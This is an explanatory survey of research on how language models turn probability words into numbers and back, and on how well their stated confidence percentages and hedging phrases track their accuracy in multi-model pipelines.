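If all models differed from people in the same way, the difference would cause no misunderstanding between models. But a person at the end of the pipeline who reads "side effects are unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model's estimate. The difference also matters to researchers who convert a model's hedges into numbers using the average values people assign to those words. Part of it could reflect a change in how people use the words, since the human figures come from studies conducted decades before these models.

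Asking models to briefly explain what a probability word means before giving a number made most models' answers steadier, but the upward shift remained, and some smaller models moved further from the human values. In a few runs, the explanation led to badly wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% because it had no context, and once 90%, after apparently reversing the scale. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" 1% because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

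### When the receiver has its own belief

In a handoff, the receiving model may already have information about whether the hedged claim is true. To test whether this matters, Belem and colleagues wrote 60 statements of general knowledge, some true and some false, and again asked how probable the speaker thought each one was. The truth of the statement should make no difference to the answer. If Maria believes it is "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, she is as confident as if she had said the same of Bogotá.

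The six models that had matched people best gave the same expression a number 7.0 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. People's answers changed much less. The gap varied widely by word, from mostly around six points for "uncertain" to 49.5 for "possible." "Possible" can mean anything from "not ruled out" to "about even," which may leave more room for the reader's own opinion.

The effect also appeared on 400 additional statements from school science questions, where nine of the ten models gave significantly lower numbers for false statements, by between 5.9 and 17.3 points. The main experiment had used each model's single most probable answer. When the researchers instead considered the whole range of probable answers, the gap was between 11 and 12 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4 and 28 points for ChatGPT.

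In the factory example, a third model that already believes the answer is 1934 would read "probably 1931" as weaker than the second model meant it, and "probably 1934" as stronger. The receiver's own belief affects how it interprets the sender's confidence. The pipeline loses part of the benefit of a separate search, since evidence counts for less when it contradicts the receiver's belief and for more when it agrees.

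A receiver with good reasons to doubt 1931 should lower its estimate, as should a listener who knows that snow is rare in October, but only once. Suppose "probably" means 70% to the sender, and the receiver by itself would give 1931 a 30% chance. If the receiver weighs both views equally, it arrives at 50%. If its doubt has already lowered its reading of "probably" to 60%, it arrives at 45% and has counted the same doubt twice. The difference is small here, but with a gap as wide as the one for "possible", the receiver's prior belief could easily matter more than what the sender wrote.

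Belem and colleagues also give an example in which the model isn't asked for a number. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages with the same structure, both reporting that scientists considered a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. Many readers would prefer the cautious headline in the second case, but a later pipeline stage that received only the headlines would wrongly infer that the two groups of scientists had expressed different degrees of confidence.

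A percentage might be less exposed to this effect, because the receiver doesn't have to translate a word into a number. Belem and colleagues gave the models only words, so they didn't test this. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 study of 19 newer models presented the words without any claim attached, so it doesn't show whether the effect has become smaller.

### From a known number to a word

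The sender does the opposite and looks for a word that fits a given probability. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version of this task. For instance, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked for the expression that best described the chance that the next one would fall below a certain height. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of their measures of consistency, but was well short of perfect on most. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved its results on only one measure.

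*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tests language models as the second stage of a pipeline. In the first stage, a simulated statistical model estimates the risk of an event, such as a flood, and outputs 100 slightly different probabilities. A language model then picks one of seven phrases for how likely the event is, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a second phrase for how firm the estimate is, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers combined ten levels of risk, from 5% to 95%, with ten degrees of spread in the probabilities, and ran nine language models in six settings, including cancer prediction and restaurant recommendations.

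Their "calibration" score checks whether the phrases come in the right order. It takes pairs of predictions that received different phrases and counts how often the stronger phrase went with the higher value, with ties counting half. A penalty then applies for phrases the model never used:

score = (share of pairs in the right order) × log(u) / log(7)

Here u is the number of phrases used. A model that used three of the seven in perfect order would score 0.56.

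GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, followed by Qwen3 32B at 0.78. Most of the others scored far lower, down to 0.18 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.4 also always chose the same phrase for the same prediction. The setting made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, but it did affect most other models, though in no consistent direction.

To test whether the weaker models had trouble extracting the risk from a list of 100 numbers, the researchers told the models the most probable value and how concentrated the numbers were. No model improved. The difficulty seems to lie in choosing a phrase for a known number, which a pipeline stage has to do when it turns an upstream percentage into a sentence.

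In a further check against ranges based on expert usage, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, while seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly. This seems to conflict with the finding that models attach higher numbers to words than people do, since such a model should need weaker words for a given number. The reference values may explain the difference. Some come from the IPCC, whose "likely" has a midpoint of 83%, so a model that uses the word for a 70% risk, as many people would, appears to overstate the risk.

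No model scored above 0.40 at judging the firmness of the estimate, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however spread out the predictions were. The scoring method partly explains the low scores. For a risk of 50%, the most scattered predictions had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points and the tightest less than two. "Completely uncertain" would be an odd description of any of them, yet a model lost points for never using it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, which is still weak for a distinction that both the US intelligence directive and the IPCC treat as essential.

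### From a number to a word and back

A model might choose words sensibly and read them sensibly but use two scales that don't match. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* includes a round-trip test for this. The researchers drew 30 numbers between 0 and 100. For each number x, they asked a model for a word or short phrase that describes this probability. In a separate query, they gave the same model only its phrase and asked what number x̂ it stands for. They repeated the whole procedure five times per number, so N = 150, and averaged the differences:

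round-trip error = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

The result should be compared with the error a model would get by ignoring its input. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33.3 on average, so a model that guessed at random would have about that error. A model that always answered 50 would do better, because its distance from a random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, which averages 25. A model with an error above 25 therefore does worse than this constant answer.

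Zero is also an unfair standard, because a model with a limited vocabulary has to round. Suppose its final answers take only k different values. The best it can do is to divide the scale into k equal intervals, each 100/k wide, and answer with the midpoint of the interval that contains x. Within an interval, the distance to the midpoint ranges from zero to half the width, and its average is a quarter of the width. The smallest possible error, which the researchers call the quantization floor, is therefore

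¼ × 100/k = 25/k

With four values, the floor is 6.25 points. With a single value it is 25, the same as for the constant answer.

| Model | Different values (k) | Floor (25/k) | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
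| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Rounding could account for more than half of GPT-5.4's error, but it explains almost none of the error for the models at the bottom of the table. The floor is a rough guide because k counts every value a model gave, even once. An erratic model gives many stray values, which lowers its floor and makes the error not explained by rounding look slightly larger.

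Qwen 14B and the last three models in the table did worse than a constant answer of 50. A constant 50 never misses by more than 50 points, while a model that confuses the two ends of the scale can miss by nearly 100. To test whether such a model still responds to the input, the researchers shuffled each model's answers among the inputs 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled answers did at least as well as the originals. This almost never happened for GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 14B, so their answers carried some information about the input. It happened about 10% of the time for Mistral 7B, which is too often to rule out chance, and Llama 3 8B was a borderline case.

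Smaller models mostly did worse than larger ones from the same family. The error was 7.6 points for Gemma 4 26B and 20.7 for the 8B version, which used about three different phrases when given the same number five times. This matters to developers who save money by using a small model for the simpler stages. When GPT-5.5 both writes and reads the phrase, putting a probability into words adds about 4.5 points of error, which will seldom change a decision, but with a small model the receiver might be better off ignoring the phrase.

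### When one model writes and another reads

In the round-trip test, each model read only the phrases it had written itself. A low error therefore shows that a model is consistent with itself, but is little evidence that another model would interpret its phrases as intended. Suppose model A uses "likely" to mean 60%, model B uses it to mean 80%, and each reads the word the same way it uses it. Both have a round-trip error of zero on this word, but if A writes "likely" and B reads it, the error is 20 points.

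More generally, let w be the phrase that A chooses for the number x, and let A(w) and B(w) be the numbers that the two models assign to that phrase. Then

|x − B(w)| ≤ |x − A(w)| + |A(w) − B(w)|

The error between two models is at most the sender's round-trip error plus the difference in how the two models read the phrase. The table covers only the first term. Some evidence on the second comes from studies that gave several models the same words. Between recent models, the difference is likely to be largest for "possible". Tang and colleagues used Chinese prompts to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text. For "almost certain", the medians of GPT-3.5 and ERNIE-4 were 11.5 points apart. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, possibly because of the translation, but most expressions changed far less.

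None of these studies had one model turn a known probability into words and a different model turn the words back into a number. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence, using phrases such as "I'd guess that" or "I'm pretty sure". People and several OpenAI models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 therefore rated sentences by three other companies' models as well as its own. Its mean squared error against the average human rating was 183, equivalent to about 13.5 points. When the prompt instead asked how decisive the sentence was, GPT-5's error rose to nearly 17 points. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points.

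These figures measure how far GPT-5's reading is from people's, not how far it is from what the writing model meant, because the writing models were given only a label such as "low confidence" and no number. The human ratings also varied more than they appear to, because Tao and colleagues kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 they collected, mainly by discarding those more than one standard deviation from the typical rating for the level the writing model had aimed for. They acknowledge that one person could reasonably rate a sentence like "I believe the answer is apple" at 30% and another at 70%.

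A developer can easily fill this gap for a particular pipeline by changing the round-trip test to send the second query to the model that will receive the phrases. If the phrases are attached to claims that model already rates as likely or unlikely, the results will also reflect those prior ratings.

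## How well do the percentages that models state match how often they are right?

A percentage is easier for the receiving model to interpret than a word, but it still has to match how often the sender is right. Language models usually state percentages that are too high, and most of these fall on a few values. Recent large models do better, and improving the prompt sometimes helps as much as using a better model.

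### Asking for a number

A developer who wants a model to state its confidence as a number has to choose how to word the request, what scale to use, when to ask, and whether to ask about one answer or several. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared five prompts.

| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Plain | Give an answer and a confidence |
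| Step by step | Reason first, then give an answer and a confidence |
| Self-probing | Judge, in a separate chat, how likely a given answer is to be right |
| Multi-step | Give a confidence for each step of the reasoning; software multiplies them |
| Top-K | Give the K best guesses, each with a probability |

No prompt was best in every case. Self-probing gave the most consistent gains with GPT-4, and Top-K did best with GPT-3.5. The multi-step prompt lowers the final confidence because it multiplies the confidences of the individual steps, so five steps at 95% each give 77%.

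Top-K makes the model write down alternatives to its answer. A stricter version, the verbalized probability distribution (VPD), adds the option "none of the above" and requires the percentages to sum to 100%. In the factory example, the second model might write "1931: 60%, 1934: 30%, none of these: 10%", and the alternative date would at least appear in its output.

A prompt can also ask for several estimates of the same probability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models judge how likely a statement was to be true, either with one figure or with five figures and a weight for each. The weighted average was at the extremes of the scale 6.5 to 39 percentage points less often than the single figure was. This held in all 15 setups, which included GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The statements had no known true probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether the less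 extreme figures were more accurate.

*CALIBER* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning models, distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning from confidence stated after it. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, but afterwards it can estimate the chance that its particular answer is right. A model that solves a type of problem 60% of the time should state 60% confidence beforehand, then a higher or lower figure depending on how the attempt went.

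But asking later doesn't always help. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number, either with its answer or in a second turn. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error was 0.23 when it gave the number with the answer and 0.34 when it gave it in a second turn.

The scale seems to matter less. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tried a scale of 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100. With the shorter scale, 99% of the confidence scores from the open model Qwen3-32B fell on its five most common values, up from 92%, but the scores were about as useful for filtering out errors.

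### Why the written figure is not a readout

A model samples a written percentage as it does any other text. Suppose the second model in the factory example gave the token "1931" a probability of 0.7, and later gave "95" a probability of 0.55. The third model would read "95%". The 0.7 is how likely the second model was to word the answer that way, and the 0.55 is how likely it was to write that figure rather than another. The way the model generates text doesn't ensure that the written 95% matches either probability, or how often such answers are right.

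*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that miscalibration is unsurprising because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. Xiong and colleagues found that the percentages models state are mostly multiples of five, as they are when people talk about confidence, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because the percentages do carry some information about which answers are right, and in newer models a fair amount.

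### From readouts to written figures

Some early work used readouts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether an answer it had proposed was true, and took the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. According to Tian and colleagues' summary of research from that period, large models that had only been pretrained were very well calibrated after a simple rescaling.

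Also in 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. Xiong and colleagues credit them with the idea of having a model state its confidence directly. Lin, Hilton and Evans mainly trained models on examples that included a confidence level, which left open whether a model without that training could state a sensible figure when asked.

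Tian and colleagues tested whether chat models could state well-calibrated percentages, because training on human feedback appeared to worsen the calibration of the models' token probabilities. They compared the stated percentages with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, and the stated percentages were usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.07 for stated percentages and 0.14 for agreement. Asking for four guesses instead of one reduced the error from 0.23 to 0.07 on science questions, but only from 0.39 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

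Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing five models on eight datasets, including arithmetic and law. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not the answer was right. The average calibration error fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's average AUROC was still only 0.63. In one test on grade-school math problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence in every one. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but because the stated figures were all the same, they couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

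The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues focused mainly on calibration and used factual questions, while much of what disappointed Xiong and colleagues was poor discrimination. Xiong and colleagues recommended combining written figures with repeated sampling. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a single written figure.

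### Written figures against agreement

Wang and Zhang repeated this comparison in June 2026 with newer models. They ran 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one document), CoQA (questions within a conversation) and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA.

Scores based on agreement are often not probabilities, so computing a calibration error requires converting them first. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fairer comparison. The table averages it over the first three datasets. In the first column, the model reasons and then states one figure. In the second, it writes a probability distribution over candidate answers. The third uses SelfCheckGPT, in which a separate model checks whether five further responses contradict the answer. SelfCheckGPT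 is on average the best of the eleven agreement methods. The last column averages the figures from five probability distributions.

| Model | One figure | One distribution | Agreement of five samples | Five distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
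| Average | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

For the first three models, agreement between responses separates right from wrong answers better than anything a model writes in a single response. For GPT-5-mini, a single distribution works better than agreement, and four more distributions add nothing. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which weakens methods that compare responses. The prompt also matters as much as the model here, since Qwen3-4B, a small model, separates right from wrong answers as well when asked for a distribution as GPT-5-mini does when asked for one figure.

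Calibration depended heavily on how hard the questions were. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.64 when it stated a single figure, which implies that it stated about 90% on average. When it gave a distribution instead, the error fell to 0.20. GPT-5-mini's error with a single figure was 0.12 on HotpotQA and 0.01 on CoQA, where it answered 96% of the questions correctly, but its AUROC on CoQA was only 0.68. A model that always states high confidence will look well calibrated on easy questions, so a good result on an easy test is weak evidence of good calibration on the multi-document questions for which developers often build pipelines.

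Averaging repeated samples can make calibration worse. When Wang and Zhang averaged five single confidence figures from GPT-5-mini on CoQA, the calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The first figures were nearly right, but a few stray answers among the repeats lowered the average.

### Frontier and reasoning models in 2026

In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. For each question, the models gave an answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was right. A quarter of the questions asked about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Another quarter asked for a specific word in a well-known book.

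Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was among the newest models. Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

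The best models no longer cluster their stated percentages near the top of the scale, at least on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range and was right more often when it stated higher percentages. It was, if anything, underconfident on all four types of question. Flash-Lite rated nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The stronger models may have been helped by the many questions where it is obvious that one can only guess, whereas a wrong intermediate answer in a pipeline seldom looks so doubtful.

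One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer got fewer answers right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but was much better at judging which ones were right, and the Brier score depends on both. Gemini got 82.7% right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so its varied figures improved the score by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right, for which a constant figure would give 0.208, so the volunteer's figures improved the score by 0.103.

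Small reasoning models still state mostly high confidence, even when they are wrong. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per math problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the incorrect answers clustered at the same high values as the correct ones. Many developers use models of this size for the cheaper stages of a pipeline.

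### When nearly every answer gets 90 or 95

A downstream stage might follow the rule "proceed if confidence is above 90%, otherwise check". Suppose the upstream model gives 100 answers with these figures:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| 70% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The rule lets 60 answers through, of which 9 are wrong. The developer may have expected an error rate below 10%, but it is 15%. The rule also sends 40 answers to be checked, although 22 of them are right. If the developer changes "above 90%" to "90% or above", 95 answers get through, of which 23 are wrong, and 35 fewer need checking. Lowering the threshold further, to 75%, lets no more answers through.

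If the budget allows 20 checks, no confidence threshold will select exactly that many answers. The stage could instead check the five answers marked 70% and a random 15 of the 35 marked 90%. On average, it would find 10 of the 27 errors.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same problem in real data. When Qwen3-32B classified 872 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. Rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold rejected 39.7%, so a developer who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject that many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence values were similarly clustered across four classification datasets, and turning on its reasoning mode changed this only a little.

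### How ties distort evaluations

Crowded figures can also mislead researchers. A common measure for filtering is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the curve as the accuracy of the accepted answers as a system rejects more and more of the low-confidence ones. If A(r) is the accuracy that remains after rejecting the share r with the lowest confidence, then

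AUARC = ∫₀¹ A(r) dr

A higher value is better. When a model states only a few different confidence values, the curve has few measured points, and the area depends on how one fills the gaps. Take a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 95%. Any threshold rejects either all of its answers or none, so the curve has only two points, 0.7 with nothing rejected and, by convention, 1 with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.85 because it treats accuracy as rising gradually as answers are rejected. A step curve, which stays at 0.7 until the next real threshold, gives 0.70.

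Merdjanovska and colleagues found that published code often joins the points with straight lines instead of steps. For Qwen3-32B, this choice reversed the ranking of five methods. Agreement among four sampled labels, which can take only a few values, came first with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). A developer who relied on the straight-line ranking would have paid for four calls to get the least useful of the five signals.

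Their remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits instead of the digits themselves. If P₁(d) and P₂(d) are the model's probabilities for digit d in the tens and units places, then

confidence = Σ 10d · P₁(d) + Σ d · P₂(d)

where both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes "95", but the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The tens contribute 86 and the units 3.5, so the confidence is 89.5% instead of 95%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

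On the movie reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and a developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, Qwen3-32B's AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four written figures gave 0.734 but took four times the compute. The gain comes mostly from breaking ties, since AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and the calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with interfaces that hide them.

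### What rescaling can repair

If a model's figures are consistently too high, a developer can correct them from outside. This takes a set of held-out questions, which are questions with known answers that the developer keeps for this purpose. One common method, temperature scaling, adjusts every figure p with a single number β:

p′ = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

A β below 1 pulls percentages toward 50%. With β = 0.39, for example, 90% becomes 70% and 95% becomes 76%. Tian and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4's single written percentages.

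| Dataset | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.201 | 0.084 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.156 |

Rescaling removed much of the error where it was large. On TriviaQA the error was already small and rose slightly, which can happen because the method picks the β that minimizes a different measure of error. The formula also can't move a figure across 50%, so it couldn't correct a stated confidence of 90% from a model that is right 26% of the time.

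A lookup table can correct stated percentages by replacing each one with the accuracy the developer measured for it. In the threshold example, 95% would become 85%, 90% would become 60%, and 70% would become 20%. The calibration error on these answers falls from 0.19 to zero and the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.17, while the AUROC stays at 0.70. The receiver now gets 85% instead of 95%, which may well change whether it proceeds, but the nine errors in that group still have the same figure as the 51 right answers. No formula that uses only the stated figure can separate them, because equal inputs give equal outputs. Separating them requires new information, such as digit probabilities, rival candidates or further samples.

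The table is also unreliable where it is based on few answers. The 20% comes from only five, so the true rate for that group could easily be 5% or 50%. The correction may also fail when the questions change. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, lists this dependence on the test questions among its reasons for calling calibration an insufficient standard. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, and its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one math test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A table fitted on the easier test would leave the model badly overconfident on the harder one. In a pipeline, the questions that reach a stage depend on the stages before it, so a developer who changes the planner or the search step may have to measure the answering model's accuracy again, even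 if that model hasn't changed.

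## Do a model's hedging words track its accuracy better or worse than its percentages?

Hedges track accuracy about as well as written percentages do if the prompt asks the model to hedge. In the broadest direct comparison, hedges were better calibrated than percentages but, on average, barely better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result also depends on the method used to convert hedges to numbers, and the accuracy of answers given with the same phrase varies considerably from task to task.

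### Two ways to score a hedge

A researcher can give a hedge the number that people usually attach to it. The alternative is to ignore human readers and count how often the model is right when it uses the phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human averages for 115 phrases, including 85% for "very likely" and 66% for "likely". Suppose the second model in the factory example answers 100 questions and uses each of these phrases half the time:

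| Phrase | Human average | Answers | Right | Model's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | 85% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| "likely" | 66% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

By human norms, "very likely" overstates the model's accuracy by 25 points and "likely" understates it by 14, which gives a calibration error of 0.20. Answers marked "likely" are correct more often than those marked "very likely", so the AUROC is 0.38, worse than chance. If the receiver instead reads each of the same phrases as the model's recorded accuracy when using it, the calibration error on these answers is zero and the AUROC is 0.62.

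When a person reads the answer, the right standard for a hedging word is how people usually interpret it. A downstream stage can instead use the model's record of how often it is right when it uses that word, if the developer has one. But the perfect calibration in the example was guaranteed, because the same 100 answers were used to set the words' values and to test them, so a fair test needs new answers.

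### Marker confidence

Papers on hedging often call such phrases "epistemic markers". Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the *marker confidence* of a phrase w as

marker confidence(w) = right answers that contain w / all answers that contain w

The researchers measured accuracy, not faithfulness, for seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, math, medicine and law. They asked each model for an answer followed by one phrase expressing its confidence. In a separate prompt, they asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead. For each dataset, they used the training questions to calculate how often answers given with each phrase were correct. They then used these rates to predict accuracy on test questions, first from the same dataset and then from the others. The table gives the average calibration errors.

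| Model | Phrases, same dataset | Phrases, other datasets | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Within a dataset, phrases tracked accuracy better than percentages for every model except GPT-4o. But the comparison favored the phrases, because the researchers fitted the phrase table to thousands of questions with known answers and left the percentages as the models wrote them. A lookup table for the percentages would probably have removed much of their error too. On other datasets, the phrases lost their advantage for every model except Llama.

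The phrases also differed little in accuracy. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their accuracies was about 20% of the mean, or 14 percentage points for a model that is right 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset included a phrase with an accuracy below 10%. That seems too strict, because all the questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice. A model that guesses on such questions is right 20% to 50% of the time, so a phrase for pure guesswork should have an accuracy in that range.

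### How many answers a phrase needs

Phrases that a model rarely uses can easily have extreme measured accuracy by chance. If a model is right 70% of the time when it says "I'm inclined to think", there is a 34% chance that its first three such answers are all correct, in which case the phrase would seem to mean certainty. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded phrases with fewer than 10 uses when comparing phrases with each other. They put the margin of error at about 23 percentage points for 10 uses, 10 points for 50 and 5 points for 200.

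Their main conclusions held when they required at least 50 or 100 uses of each phrase. But at 100 uses, the standard deviation between phrases fell from 20% to 12% of the mean, so some of the original spread was probably noise.

Because of these margins, a phrase table takes a lot of data to build. If a model uses a phrase in 2% of its answers, a developer needs about 2,500 questions with known answers to see it 50 times. Percentages need less data because they come in a known order. A developer can fit one curve to all of them, so that answers marked 80% and 90% help to correct the value for 85%. With phrases, the developer doesn't know in advance where "I'm inclined to think" belongs between "probably" and "perhaps".

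### When "very likely" scores 36%

Duan and colleagues also measured accuracy, but they fitted the value of each phrase instead of counting. Their method gives phrase i a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 and averages the scores of all the phrases in an answer to get c. It then looks for the scores that minimize

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

averaged over the answers, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer contained only one phrase, the best score for each phrase would simply be its accuracy. With several phrases in an answer, the score depends on the whole combination. An extra term pulls phrases with similar wording toward each other, to steady the values of rare ones.

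On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-4o's "very likely" scored 0.355, compared with the human average of 0.853. Its "likely" scored 0.000 and its "almost certain" scored 0.677. Taken literally, the 0.355 would mean that GPT-4o was wrong about two times in three when it called an answer "very likely".

That reading is doubtful. The method used 300 training questions per dataset, and the SciQ table has 23 entries, so if each answer contained one phrase, each phrase appeared in an average of 13 answers. Seven other entries, including "because", "typically" and "closely tied", have the same score of exactly 0.355. The eight phrases probably don't all have the same accuracy, so the score may reflect the fitting procedure more than how GPT-4o uses "very likely".

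The results on new questions are more reliable because they don't depend on any single phrase. When hedges were scored by human averages, GPT-4o's had an AUROC of 0.41 on grade-school math problems, meaning its wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than its correct ones. The fitted scores raised this to around 0.6. They also improved the AUROC for other models and datasets, usually by less. A particular sender can therefore systematically mislead a receiver that interprets hedges as people do, as in the example with "likely" and "very likely".

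### Does a phrase keep its meaning across tasks?

For the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the accuracy of answers given with a particular hedging phrase mostly followed the difficulty of the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two. This would be expected if a model uses "fairly certain" for most of its answers, whatever the subject, because the phrase would then accompany mostly correct answers on an easy dataset and many wrong ones on a hard dataset.

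The order of the phrases also varied between datasets, so a receiver could not rely on even their ranking. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. Even between an easy and a hard set of math problems, it was just 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. More accurate models kept the order more consistent.

Liu and Cohan asked the same question about faithfulness in May 2026, using 13 mostly newer models and 11 datasets. Within a dataset, a model's average internal confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with that phrase, with an error of 8 to 16 points depending on the model. When the average came from a different dataset, the error was 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26.

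Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error between datasets, at 12 points, but this isn't necessarily a good sign, because the internal confidence behind its phrases also varied very little. A model that used every phrase at the same level of confidence would be perfectly stable between datasets, but readers couldn't use its phrases to tell its more confident answers from its less confident ones.

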